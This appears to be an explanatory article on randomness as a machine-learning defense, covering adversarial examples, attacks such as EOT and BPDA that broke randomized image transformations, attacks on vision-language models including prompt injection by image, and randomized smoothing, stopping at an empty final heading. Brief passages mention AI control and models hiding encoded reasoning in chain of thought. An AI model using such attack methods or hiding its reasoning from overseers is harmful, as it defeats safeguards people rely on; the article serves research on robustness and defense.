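# Randomness as a safeguard in machine learning, from image classifiers to AI control

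## What randomness can do against an adversary

A randomized defense protects a machine-learning system by leaving part of its behavior to chance. The designer may add noise to every input, pick one of several models at random for each query, or send a random sample of work to a human checker. The aim is usually to keep an attacker from predicting what the system will do. The idea is older than machine learning. Tax offices choose some of their audits at random, and by the mid-twentieth century game theorists had shown that a player facing a clever opponent often does best to choose randomly. In machine learning, some randomized defenses come with a mathematical proof, while others failed soon after publication. Much of the difference depends on what is random, when the defender draws it, and what the attacker can do about the draw.

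### Adversarial examples

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, which take in a picture's pixel values and return a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces it. A neural network labels a photograph "panda", and adding a pattern too faint to notice changes the label to "gibbon". The pattern shifts the pixel values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

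To find the pattern, they computed the gradient of the model's error, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. They then shifted every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. They explained why this works with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, and the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though each shift is too small to see.

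Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel, and its typical effect grows only with the square root of n. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of equal size, the chosen pattern moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise typically does. A model can therefore be stable under random noise and still fail against a change chosen by an adversary.

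Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise gave a network for handwritten digits almost no protection against adversarial examples. The original network misclassified 89.4% of them. After training with noise added to the images, the error was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial examples themselves, now called adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%.

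Random testing has the same weakness as random training. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary does not sample at random and may find one directly.

No defense can hold against unlimited changes, since an attacker could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, which is the largest distance allowed between the original and altered images. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers.

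The standard attack within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient, moves the image slightly in the harmful direction, and, if the result is outside the budget, replaces it with the nearest permitted image. It repeats these steps, often a hundred times or more. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

Adversarial training needs no randomness once the model is in use, so its results are a fair baseline for defenses that do. Adversarially trained models still lose substantial accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles 98 of them, published from 2018 to 2024, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their accuracy under attack averages 53.4% at a budget of 8/255. The most robust one classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary model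 reaches 99.5% on untouched images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a strong model that falls from 79.7% to 62.3% at a budget of 4/255.

### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy figure means little without knowing what the attacker could access. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and the full design of the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states one exception for randomized defenses. The white-box attacker knows the distribution from which the defense draws its random values, but not the values it will draw at test time.

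An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense in use, and it can be much more effective than an ordinary attack. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, studied networks that label every pixel of a scene. Transforming the input, for instance by rescaling it, made those networks much more robust to adversarial examples made without accounting for the transformation. The improvement was "rather marginal" when the attack was designed with the transformation in mind.

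A defense may still be breakable even if its inventors have tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one using techniques already in the literature. Any reported robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound, which a later attack may lower.

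The practice of assuming that the attacker knows so much comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public. Keys are the better thing to rely on because an army can replace a leaked key in minutes, while replacing a leaked design may take years.

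In a randomized defense, the random draw serves as the key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace any such secret easily and that an attacker not be able to extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn anew for every query meets both requirements, but randomness drawn once and reused may not. Their example is a defense that adds one fixed random vector to the network's output. An attacker who has the weights can compute the original output and subtract it from what the system returned to recover the vector.

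Most of a computer's random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure whose entire output follows from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the procedure can compute every draw, even if the draws look random.

### Matching pennies

A children's game is the simplest setting in which a secret random choice is useful. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their pennies at the same time. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and otherwise Odd does.

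Suppose Odd shows heads with probability p, and Even knows p. Even gains an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies a round by always showing heads, and 1 − 2p by always showing tails. Even chooses whichever is larger, so Odd loses an average of |2p − 1| pennies a round. If Odd always shows heads, he loses a penny every round. If he shows heads 70% of the time, he loses an average of 0.4 pennies. His average loss is zero only when p = ½, and in that case knowing p doesn't help Even.

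Koller and Pfeffer point out in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that a player using any optimal randomized strategy in a two-player game of pure competition does no worse if the opponent learns the strategy. They thought this especially useful for game-playing programs, because opponents can sometimes read a program's code and can work out how a deterministic program plays by testing it enough. A classifier on a public server is exposed in the same way.

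The result holds only if Even has to commit before seeing Odd's coin. If Even sees the coin first, Even will match it every time, and Odd will lose just as much by flipping a fair coin as by always playing heads. So the defender must either make the random draw after the opponent has committed or keep it hidden until then.

If an adversary learns the outcome of a random draw, the defender can end up worse off than with no randomness at all. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe a game in which Hider puts either one gold coin in the left hand or two in the right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. Without randomness, Hider's safest strategy is always to use the left hand, which loses at most one coin. If Hider instead chooses at random, using the left hand with probability ⅔, the expected loss falls to ⅔ of a coin whichever hand Chooser picks. Hider can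 risk putting two coins in the right hand some of the time because Chooser doesn't know when. If Chooser can see which hand is full, the random strategy loses one coin two-thirds of the time and two coins the rest, an average of 1⅓, which is more than Hider would lose by always using the left hand.

In matching pennies, Even has no move that beats both heads and tails, but someone attacking a classifier may well have a single altered image that fools the model whatever the random draw. Choosing randomly among the defender's options doesn't help against such an image. Researchers have to determine case by case whether one exists within the limit on how much the attacker can change the image.

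### What the randomness is for

Designers use randomness for several purposes, one of which is to hide a choice. They use it this way in matching pennies, in random inspections and in picking a classifier at random. Randomness is also used to hide choices in AI control, which is work on keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to act against their users' wishes. Researchers in that field treat the system as a possible adversary and ask whether the safeguards around it would still hold.

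Randomness can also be used for averaging, which needs little secrecy. The system runs an ordinary model, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the base classifier returns "panda" on 60% of noisy copies and "gibbon" on the others, a vote over 101 copies comes out "panda" about 98 times in 100. The vote shares also change slowly as the image changes, because two images that differ by much less than the noise produce nearly the same population of noisy copies. Randomized smoothing uses this fact to prove that small enough changes to an image won't change the winning label. An attacker who simulates the vote learns only what they could learn by asking for the label. The quality of the random numbers still matters, because the vote has to be a fair sample.

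A defense that hides its random choice benefits when its answers vary from one draw to the next. Taking a vote over many random copies makes the system more reliable by removing that variation, but it also makes the system predictable again.

Randomness can also destroy information. Suppose a sender transmits a yes or no as a single bit, and a defender intercepts it and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip it. The receiver learns nothing about the original bit without knowing how the coin fell. Weaker noise lets some information through. If the defender flips each bit with a probability of 40%, a sender who repeats the bit 101 times gets it through by majority about 98 times in 100, by the same arithmetic as the vote on the panda. Noise of this kind more often slows a message down than stops it. With images, defenders hope that noise will obscure the attacker's faint pattern and leave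 the panda recognizable.

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. People read it to see how the model reached that answer, which works only if the words mean what they appear to mean. But the text may carry encoded reasoning, in a form its human readers do not understand. Randomly rewording the text is one way to try to destroy the encoded reasoning.

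### How attackers get around it

An attacker who cannot predict a single draw may still be able to average over many. If single draws have a standard deviation of s, the average of m independent draws typically misses the true mean by s/√m. A hundred draws cut the error to a tenth, and ten thousand cut it to a hundredth. A white-box attacker knows the distribution and can make all these draws on a private copy of the system, without querying the defender. Tramèr and colleagues describe the most common version, in which the attacker replaces the gradient of a randomized model with the mean of its gradients over n independent draws, which takes n times the computation. The attacker is looking for an image that fools the model on most draws, and averaging cannot produce one if none exists within the perturbation budget.

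Retrying requires less of an attacker. An attack that works on only 5% of draws has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 60. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of failure. Someone sending images to an anonymous web service loses nothing by failing, whereas an embezzler whom an auditor catches on the first attempt does not get a second. Average robust accuracy does not reflect the effect of retrying, because it counts only one attempt per image.

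The attacker may also learn the draw by stealing the seed, tampering with the generator, or probing a system whose randomness never changes. If the defender makes a new draw for each query, the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from earlier answers, but can resubmit a failed image and hope for a better draw. Fixed randomness makes resubmission useless because the same image always gets the same answer, but each answer gives the attacker evidence about a secret that the defender keeps using.

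## Random image transformations and how they were broken

In 2017, two research groups proposed protecting image classifiers by changing every picture at random before the network processes it. An adversarial pattern depends on exact pixel positions and values, so a small random shift or distortion might disrupt it. Both defenses make a new random change for each query and can be added in front of an existing network. By 2018, other researchers had reduced the accuracy of both to zero.

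### Resizing, padding and cropping

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defense for networks that take images of 299 by 299 pixels. The defense resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then adds random amounts of zero padding on each side until the image measures 331 by 331. An image left at 299 pixels has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions, an image of 330 pixels has 4, and all the sizes together give 12,528 patterns. On ordinary images that all four test networks had classified correctly, the defense lowered accuracy only slightly, from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%.

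The researchers tested the defense against attackers who knew increasingly more about it. A strong iterative attack reduced one standard network, Inception-v3, to 0% accuracy. When the attacker did not know about the random layers, adding them restored accuracy to 96.9%. The best-informed attacker in the tests optimized each image against 21 fixed patterns at once, which reduced accuracy to 62.9% with the iterative attack and 32.8% with a cruder one-step attack. An attacker could in principle optimize against all 12,528 patterns, but the researchers called this "computationally impossible".

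A smaller experiment seemed to support them. They padded images by a single pixel, which leaves only four possible positions, and designed the attack to fool the model in three of them at once. Inception-v3 then classified 0.8% of images correctly in those three positions, but 70.2% in the fourth, which the attack had not used.

Xie and colleagues also combined the defense with an adversarially trained network and entered it in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The combination correctly classified 92.4% of the adversarial images from 156 attacks and came second of 107 entries. The adversarially trained network alone scored 77.3% and came 56th.

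Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet. Two of them, JPEG compression and storing each color value in only 3 bits, involve no chance. The other three do:

- Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from the image, enlarges each one, and averages the network's predictions.
- Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and computes the simplest image that fits them.
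- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the ten closest matches in a database of a million patches.

Averaging predictions over crops let the network classify 40% to 60% of images correctly under four kinds of attack. Its accuracy on untouched images was 76%. Guo and colleagues said their best defenses were strong because they used randomness and steps with no usable gradient. They also criticized earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which says a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Yet the attacker in this test had the network's weights but did not know that the defender was transforming the images.

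### Attacking the average

Athalye and colleagues broke both defenses in 2018 with a modified form of projected gradient descent. Madry and colleagues had set out the ordinary form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). If xᵢ is the image after i steps and y is the correct label, the next image is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(f(xᵢ), y) ) ]

Here L is the model's error and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, and Π brings the result back inside the perturbation budget.

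With a random transformation in front, the classifier becomes f_θ(x) = f(t_θ(x)), where θ stands for the random draw (for Xie's defense, the size and position). The gradient now changes with every draw. A step that raises the error for one position of the image may lower it for another. The attacker therefore aims to raise the average error over all draws, written E_θ[L(f_θ(x), y)], and can find the gradient of this average from a simple identity:

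∇ E_θ[ L(f_θ(x), y) ] = E_θ[ ∇L(f_θ(x), y) ]

The gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient. With two equally likely transformations, the average error is half of one error plus half of the other, so its slope is half of one slope plus half of the other. The same holds for 12,528 patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the right-hand side from m random draws at each step:

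xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(f_θⱼ(xᵢ), y) ) ], with j running from 1 to m

This is why the attack that Xie and colleagues thought impossible took little computation. The number of possible patterns doesn't affect how many draws are needed for the average. Drawing new patterns at every step also keeps the attack from being fitted to a fixed set of patterns, the problem Athalye and colleagues identified in the 21-pattern test.

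Athalye and three other researchers had first developed expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from most camera angles. They treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as the random transformation, averaged over viewpoints, and manufactured objects that worked. An attacker faces much the same task when a classifier shifts its own input at random.

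EOT reduced accuracy under random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the defended network misclassified it ten times out of ten. A single altered image therefore worked on practically every random draw, so the attacker did not need to keep retrying until a lucky one.

Breaking Guo's transformations required a second technique. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real transformation to compute the model's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Since a JPEG looks almost the same as the original, the approximation can treat the output as equal to the input. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the random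 crops, BPDA against compression and bit reduction, and both against quilting and total variance minimization. Accuracy under the strongest of these defenses fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

### Twenty-five transformations at once

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) next tried using more randomness. Their paper, *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, proposed BaRT, which combines many weak defenses. It has 25 transformations and applies up to ten of them to each image, in random order and with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists swirling, zooming, added noise, color changes and grayscale conversion among them. The team could defeat each transformation individually, but expected that no single perturbation would work against all the combinations.

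NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports results on ImageNet. With ten transformations, accuracy was 36% under an attack that used both EOT and BPDA, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The paper describes this as a 24-fold improvement. Accuracy on untouched images fell from 76% to 65%.

The team also argued that its defense made attacks require a lot of computation. Running all its attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's machines, and the team compared this to cryptography, where a defense only has to make attacks take too much computation to be practical. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, writing that if two defenses are equally robust and one takes ten times as long to attack, the extra time does not make it more robust. The comparison with cryptography also makes the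 defense look stronger than it is. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, so a defender can make that attack impractical with little extra computation. An attacker averaging gradients needs only four times as many draws to cut the noise in half.

BaRT held up for about three years, until *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the original test had used poor gradients. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and took gradients from those networks. Each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it. A random crop can move parts of a 224-pixel image much farther than that, so the imitation of cropping failed badly.

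Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It classified 88.1% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.3% under an attack that used the imitation gradients, to 36.5% under one that treated the transformations as if they did nothing, and to 25.2% under one that used exact gradients wherever they existed.

They then tried to build the strongest defense of this type, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning the settings automatically to maximize robustness. The tuned defense classified 89.0% of Imagenette images correctly without an attack, 70.8% under the standard EOT attack, and 6.3% under their own attack.

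Most of the improvement came from making the gradients less noisy. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of a noisy gradient method after T steps shrinks roughly as 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. The new attack averages the network's raw class scores over the draws before computing the error, which it defines as the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right one. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these gradients vary less between draws. It also uses momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps and random deviations cancel over time. Without momentum the attack left 51% accuracy, and with momentum as the only improvement it left 23%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before it stopped improving.

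AutoAttack, a popular automatic benchmark, left the same defense at 85.5% accuracy even with EOT added, so an evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the defense was nearly unbreakable. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. Against a random defense, that error may be luck, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

The tuned defense did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.9% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) calls BaRT one of the few defenses that still show robustness against tailored attacks, citing a similar figure of 29%. That is true, but two adversarially trained networks in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues kept 45.3% and 46.9% without randomness. Adding adversarial training to the random transformations raised their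 accuracy to 41.3%, still below both networks.

### Breaking the defenses without EOT

By this time researchers commonly assumed that a randomized defense defeats ordinary attacks and forces the attacker to use EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, starting with a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The attacker had 50 gradient computations per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255. An EOT attack with ten steps, each averaging gradients over five random rotations, succeeded on 100% of images, and so did an ordinary attack with 50 steps, each using one rotation. When the attacker had to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, both attacks succeeded 99.0% of the time.

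They then went back to five defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT: those of Xie and Guo, a method that switches off random neurons, a network that passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, and a statistical test for detecting adversarial images. They reused the original attack code but took only one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
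|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random neuron removal | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Strongest signals only | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection test | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The defense with 12,528 patterns thus fell to 200 gradient computations.

A plain attack can do this because it makes a new random draw at every step. If the steps are small, the image barely changes between them, and the sum of many steps approximates an average over many draws. Suppose the gradient for some pixel value points up on 60% of draws and down on 40%. Any single step may go the wrong way, but after 100 steps the value has moved up about 60 times and down about 40, a net movement of about 20 steps in the right direction. Large steps would disrupt this averaging, since the value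 would soon hit the edge of the budget and then move back and forth near it.

Explicitly averaging gradients over several random draws at each step starts to help the attacker when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, used as an ordinary defense without its proof of robustness. The defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. When both attacks used 1,000 gradients, 100 steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 plain steps with one draw each. With half as much noise, plain attacks did well if they ran for more steps.

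Averaging gradients before taking the sign can matter, in part because the sign function discards each gradient's size. If a pixel's gradient is +5 on 30% of draws and −1 on the rest, its average is +0.8, so the attack should increase the pixel's value. A plain attack uses only the sign of each draw, so it will decrease the value 70% of the time.

### Robustness against accuracy

Adding more randomness, as these results suggest, distorts the images more, and a classifier not trained on heavily distorted images makes many mistakes on them. Defenders therefore usually retrain it on transformed images, and many also take a vote over several draws. Both measures push the system towards giving the same answer whatever the draw, which Gao and colleagues call invariance. In the extreme case, F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every image and every draw, and the defended classifier behaves exactly like the undefended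 one.

They illustrate the problem with a classifier whose only input is a number x. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed around the class value with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers with the sign of x, which is right 84% of the time.

If an attacker can move x by up to 0.5, the classifier still answers correctly only when x was on the correct side by more than 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of originally correct answers that remain correct, which here is 69/84, or about 82%.

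The defender then adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 before classifying. This shifts both classes upward. The classifier now labels 92% of class +1 correctly but only 50% of class −1, so overall accuracy falls to 71%. Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1, which cancels the shift and brings accuracy back to 76%. A majority vote over many draws of the noise cancels the remaining randomness, so the classifier again outputs the sign of x.

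| Stage | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random noise added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| After retraining | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| After majority voting | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The survival rate rises when the defender adds noise and falls again as accuracy recovers. The last column, computed from the same formulas, gives robust accuracy in the usual sense, as a share of all inputs. By that measure, the noise never helps. It makes many answers wrong before any attack, and the survival rate leaves these out because it covers only answers that were correct to begin with. Gao and colleagues also conclude that the apparent robustness of such defenses comes from the errors they introduce.

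Their theorem generalizes the pattern. In a setting of this kind, where the defender shifts the decision threshold and takes a majority vote to recover accuracy, the defense provides strictly less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant to the randomness. The proof does not cover neural networks, so they tested those separately, applying up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images. Retraining on transformed images raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%. With smoothing noise of 0.3 or more, forcing the classifier to output a chosen label was almost impossible before retraining and much easier afterwards.

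The example also simplifies voting, because with a single threshold and symmetric noise, the vote restores the original classifier exactly. An image classifier has a complicated boundary between classes, and voting over noisy copies can change the boundary's shape. For this reason, Gao and colleagues make an exception for randomized smoothing, which uses the vote to certify an answer.

In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by replacing the majority vote. A vote counts only the winning label on each random draw and ignores how the network's confidence varies across draws. They trained a small second classifier, using only clean images, to recognize the correct label from that variation. On CIFAR-10 it beat majority voting by 6.4 percentage points on clean images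 and by 3.6 on images that had fooled the undefended network. The gain on clean images shows that the voting rule caused part of the lost accuracy. The trade-off remains, however, because a white-box attacker can include the second classifier in the attack.

### Attackers with few queries or little knowledge

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the model and can run it privately as often as they like. The case for random transformations is stronger when the attacker must send every query to a service. Such an attacker has to estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, and a random transformation makes those scores noisy. Suppose a small change to the image raises the score of a wrong label by 0.01. With a deterministic model, the attacker could measure that change in two queries. If the random transformation makes scores vary with a standard deviation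 of 0.1, the attacker must average 800 queries for each version of the image, or 1,600 in all, to measure the change with a typical error of half its size.

Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing makes attacks harder in this situation. In their summary for a wider audience, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they add that they found no evidence that it works against white-box attackers. Even the advantage over outsiders may not last, because an attacker may work out from the service's answers which transformations it uses, then average over them on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing the set.

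They suggest that future defenses use randomness differently, by dividing a task into independent parts, each sufficient for a correct answer, and choosing among them at random. Some speech-recognition tasks might allow this, because a model can identify a spoken keyword from any one of several frequency bands. If an alteration that fools one part does not fool the others, the attacker must spread the same budget across all of them, and the defender can gain robustness without losing accuracy.

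### Vision-language models

Researchers still use random preprocessing to test attacks on vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and answer in text. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tests its attack against defenses including random rotation and the resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. It also tests newer defenses that compare a model's responses to several partial views of the image, such as five copies with a random 20% of the pixels blacked out, or three different crops.

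Many of these attackers do not have the target's weights, so they optimize an image against models they can run and hope that it also works on the target. Preprocessing the image makes these attacks less successful but does not stop them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 43.3% over eight vision-language models. JPEG compression, which is not random, reduced this to 29.4%. DiffPure, which adds random noise and then removes it with an image generator, reduced it to 25.8%.

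EOT helps this kind of attacker too. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three attacks on four commercial and open models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defenses were JPEG compression, blurring and the method that compares three crops. All three attacks became weaker against the stronger defenses. When optimized over randomly transformed images, two of the attacks succeeded more often against every combination of model and defense, while results for the third were mixed.

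*PDA* (2026) reports the most favorable recent result, for a defense that varies the text in the task and relies on agreement among the results. Under ordinary PGD at a budget of 2/255, the defense raised accuracy from 25% to 57% on one set of images and from 45% to 75% on a set of questions about pictures. Across three EOT attacks aimed at its random variation, the lowest accuracies were 53% and 70%. These small drops are encouraging but weak evidence, because the standard EOT attack also left the tuned defense of Sitawarin and colleagues at 70.8%, and a less noisy attack then reduced it to 6.3%.

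## Randomized smoothing: noise that yields a proof

Random resizing and BaRT both looked strong until someone built a better attack. Randomized smoothing comes with a theorem. For a given image, it gives a distance, called the certified radius, within which no change can alter the classifier's answer, however the attacker found the change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the theorem that most later work uses. Two other teams had already proved guarantees for the same method, but their formulas gave smaller radii than can be proved.

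### The smoothed classifier

Let f(x) be the label that the base classifier gives to an image x. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label over noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, one for each pixel value, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise, although a person can usually still see what a large photograph shows.

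A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with noise gives almost no protection by itself. Smoothing also trains with noise, but its guarantee comes from classifying an image by a vote over noisy copies of it.

The theorem measures changes by straight-line distance. Cohen and colleagues note that, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

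### Finding the worst case

Suppose there are only two classes, "panda" and "gibbon", and f outputs "panda" for a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker adds a change δ of length r to x. The smoothed classifier still outputs "panda" if f does so for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

A large network is too complicated for anyone to work out directly what it does on those copies. The proof therefore assumes nothing about f except the share p, and considers the function that has this share at x and gives "panda" the fewest votes at x + δ. If "panda" wins for that function, it also wins for f.

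The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centered on x. The noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud whose center is a distance r away. The two clouds differ only along the line that joins their centers, so all that matters about a point is its position t along that line, with t = 0 at the original image and t = r at the altered one. The density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

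exp( rt/σ² − r²/(2σ²) )

This ratio rises with t. Points at low t are common in the original cloud and rare in the altered one, so "panda" answers there add a lot to the "panda" share at x and little at x + δ. The worst f answers "panda" only at the lowest values of t. Any other function with the same share p must answer "gibbon" somewhere at low t and "panda" somewhere at higher t. Swapping the answers on two such regions that have equal weight in the original cloud leaves p unchanged and reduces the "panda" votes in the altered cloud. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

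The worst base classifier is therefore linear. It answers "panda" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and "gibbon" on the other. To locate the boundary, let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A share p of the original cloud lies below the boundary, which puts the boundary at t = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the altered cloud, whose center is at t = r, the share below the same boundary is

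Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This is above one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and "panda" gets 99% of the votes, R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 would leave "panda" with at least 63% of the votes. The radius shrinks quickly as the vote gets closer, to 0.64 at 90% of the votes and 0.13 at 60%.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. But that length is spread over 150,528 directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one of them. The attacker's change lies along a single direction, so the radius is comparable to σ.

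### More classes, and a tight bound

With more than two classes, let p_A be the share of the winning class and p_B the share of the runner-up. The same reasoning gives the winner at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) of the votes after the change, and the runner-up at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The first is larger than the second as long as r is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

If "panda" has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, this formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, about three times the two-class figure. In practice, researchers usually use the smaller radius. They assume that all the remaining votes went to a single rival, which turns the formula back into σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and leaves only one number to estimate.

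Cohen and colleagues also proved that their bound is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier, the linear one from the proof, has exactly the observed vote shares and gives a different answer after the change. Therefore, no proof that uses only the vote shares can guarantee a larger radius. A real network may well be robust to much larger changes, but proving it would take more information about the network.

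### Why averaging doesn't help the attacker

Expectation over transformation (EOT) beat the defenses of Xie and Guo by averaging over many random draws. An attacker can average over a smoothed classifier's noise in the same way, but even learning the average exactly doesn't get around the theorem, because the theorem is about that average. For each image, the share of noisy copies that f labels "panda" is a fixed number, so g is a deterministic function, and its answer is the same for every image within the radius.

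The theorem also holds for any f, so the guarantee applies even if an attacker has the weights. The noise doesn't need to be secret either, but it does need to follow the stated distribution, and a tampered random number generator can break that condition.

Nobody can compute g exactly, so the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. This reintroduces some randomness, and the estimate can be wrong.

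### Certifying an answer by sampling

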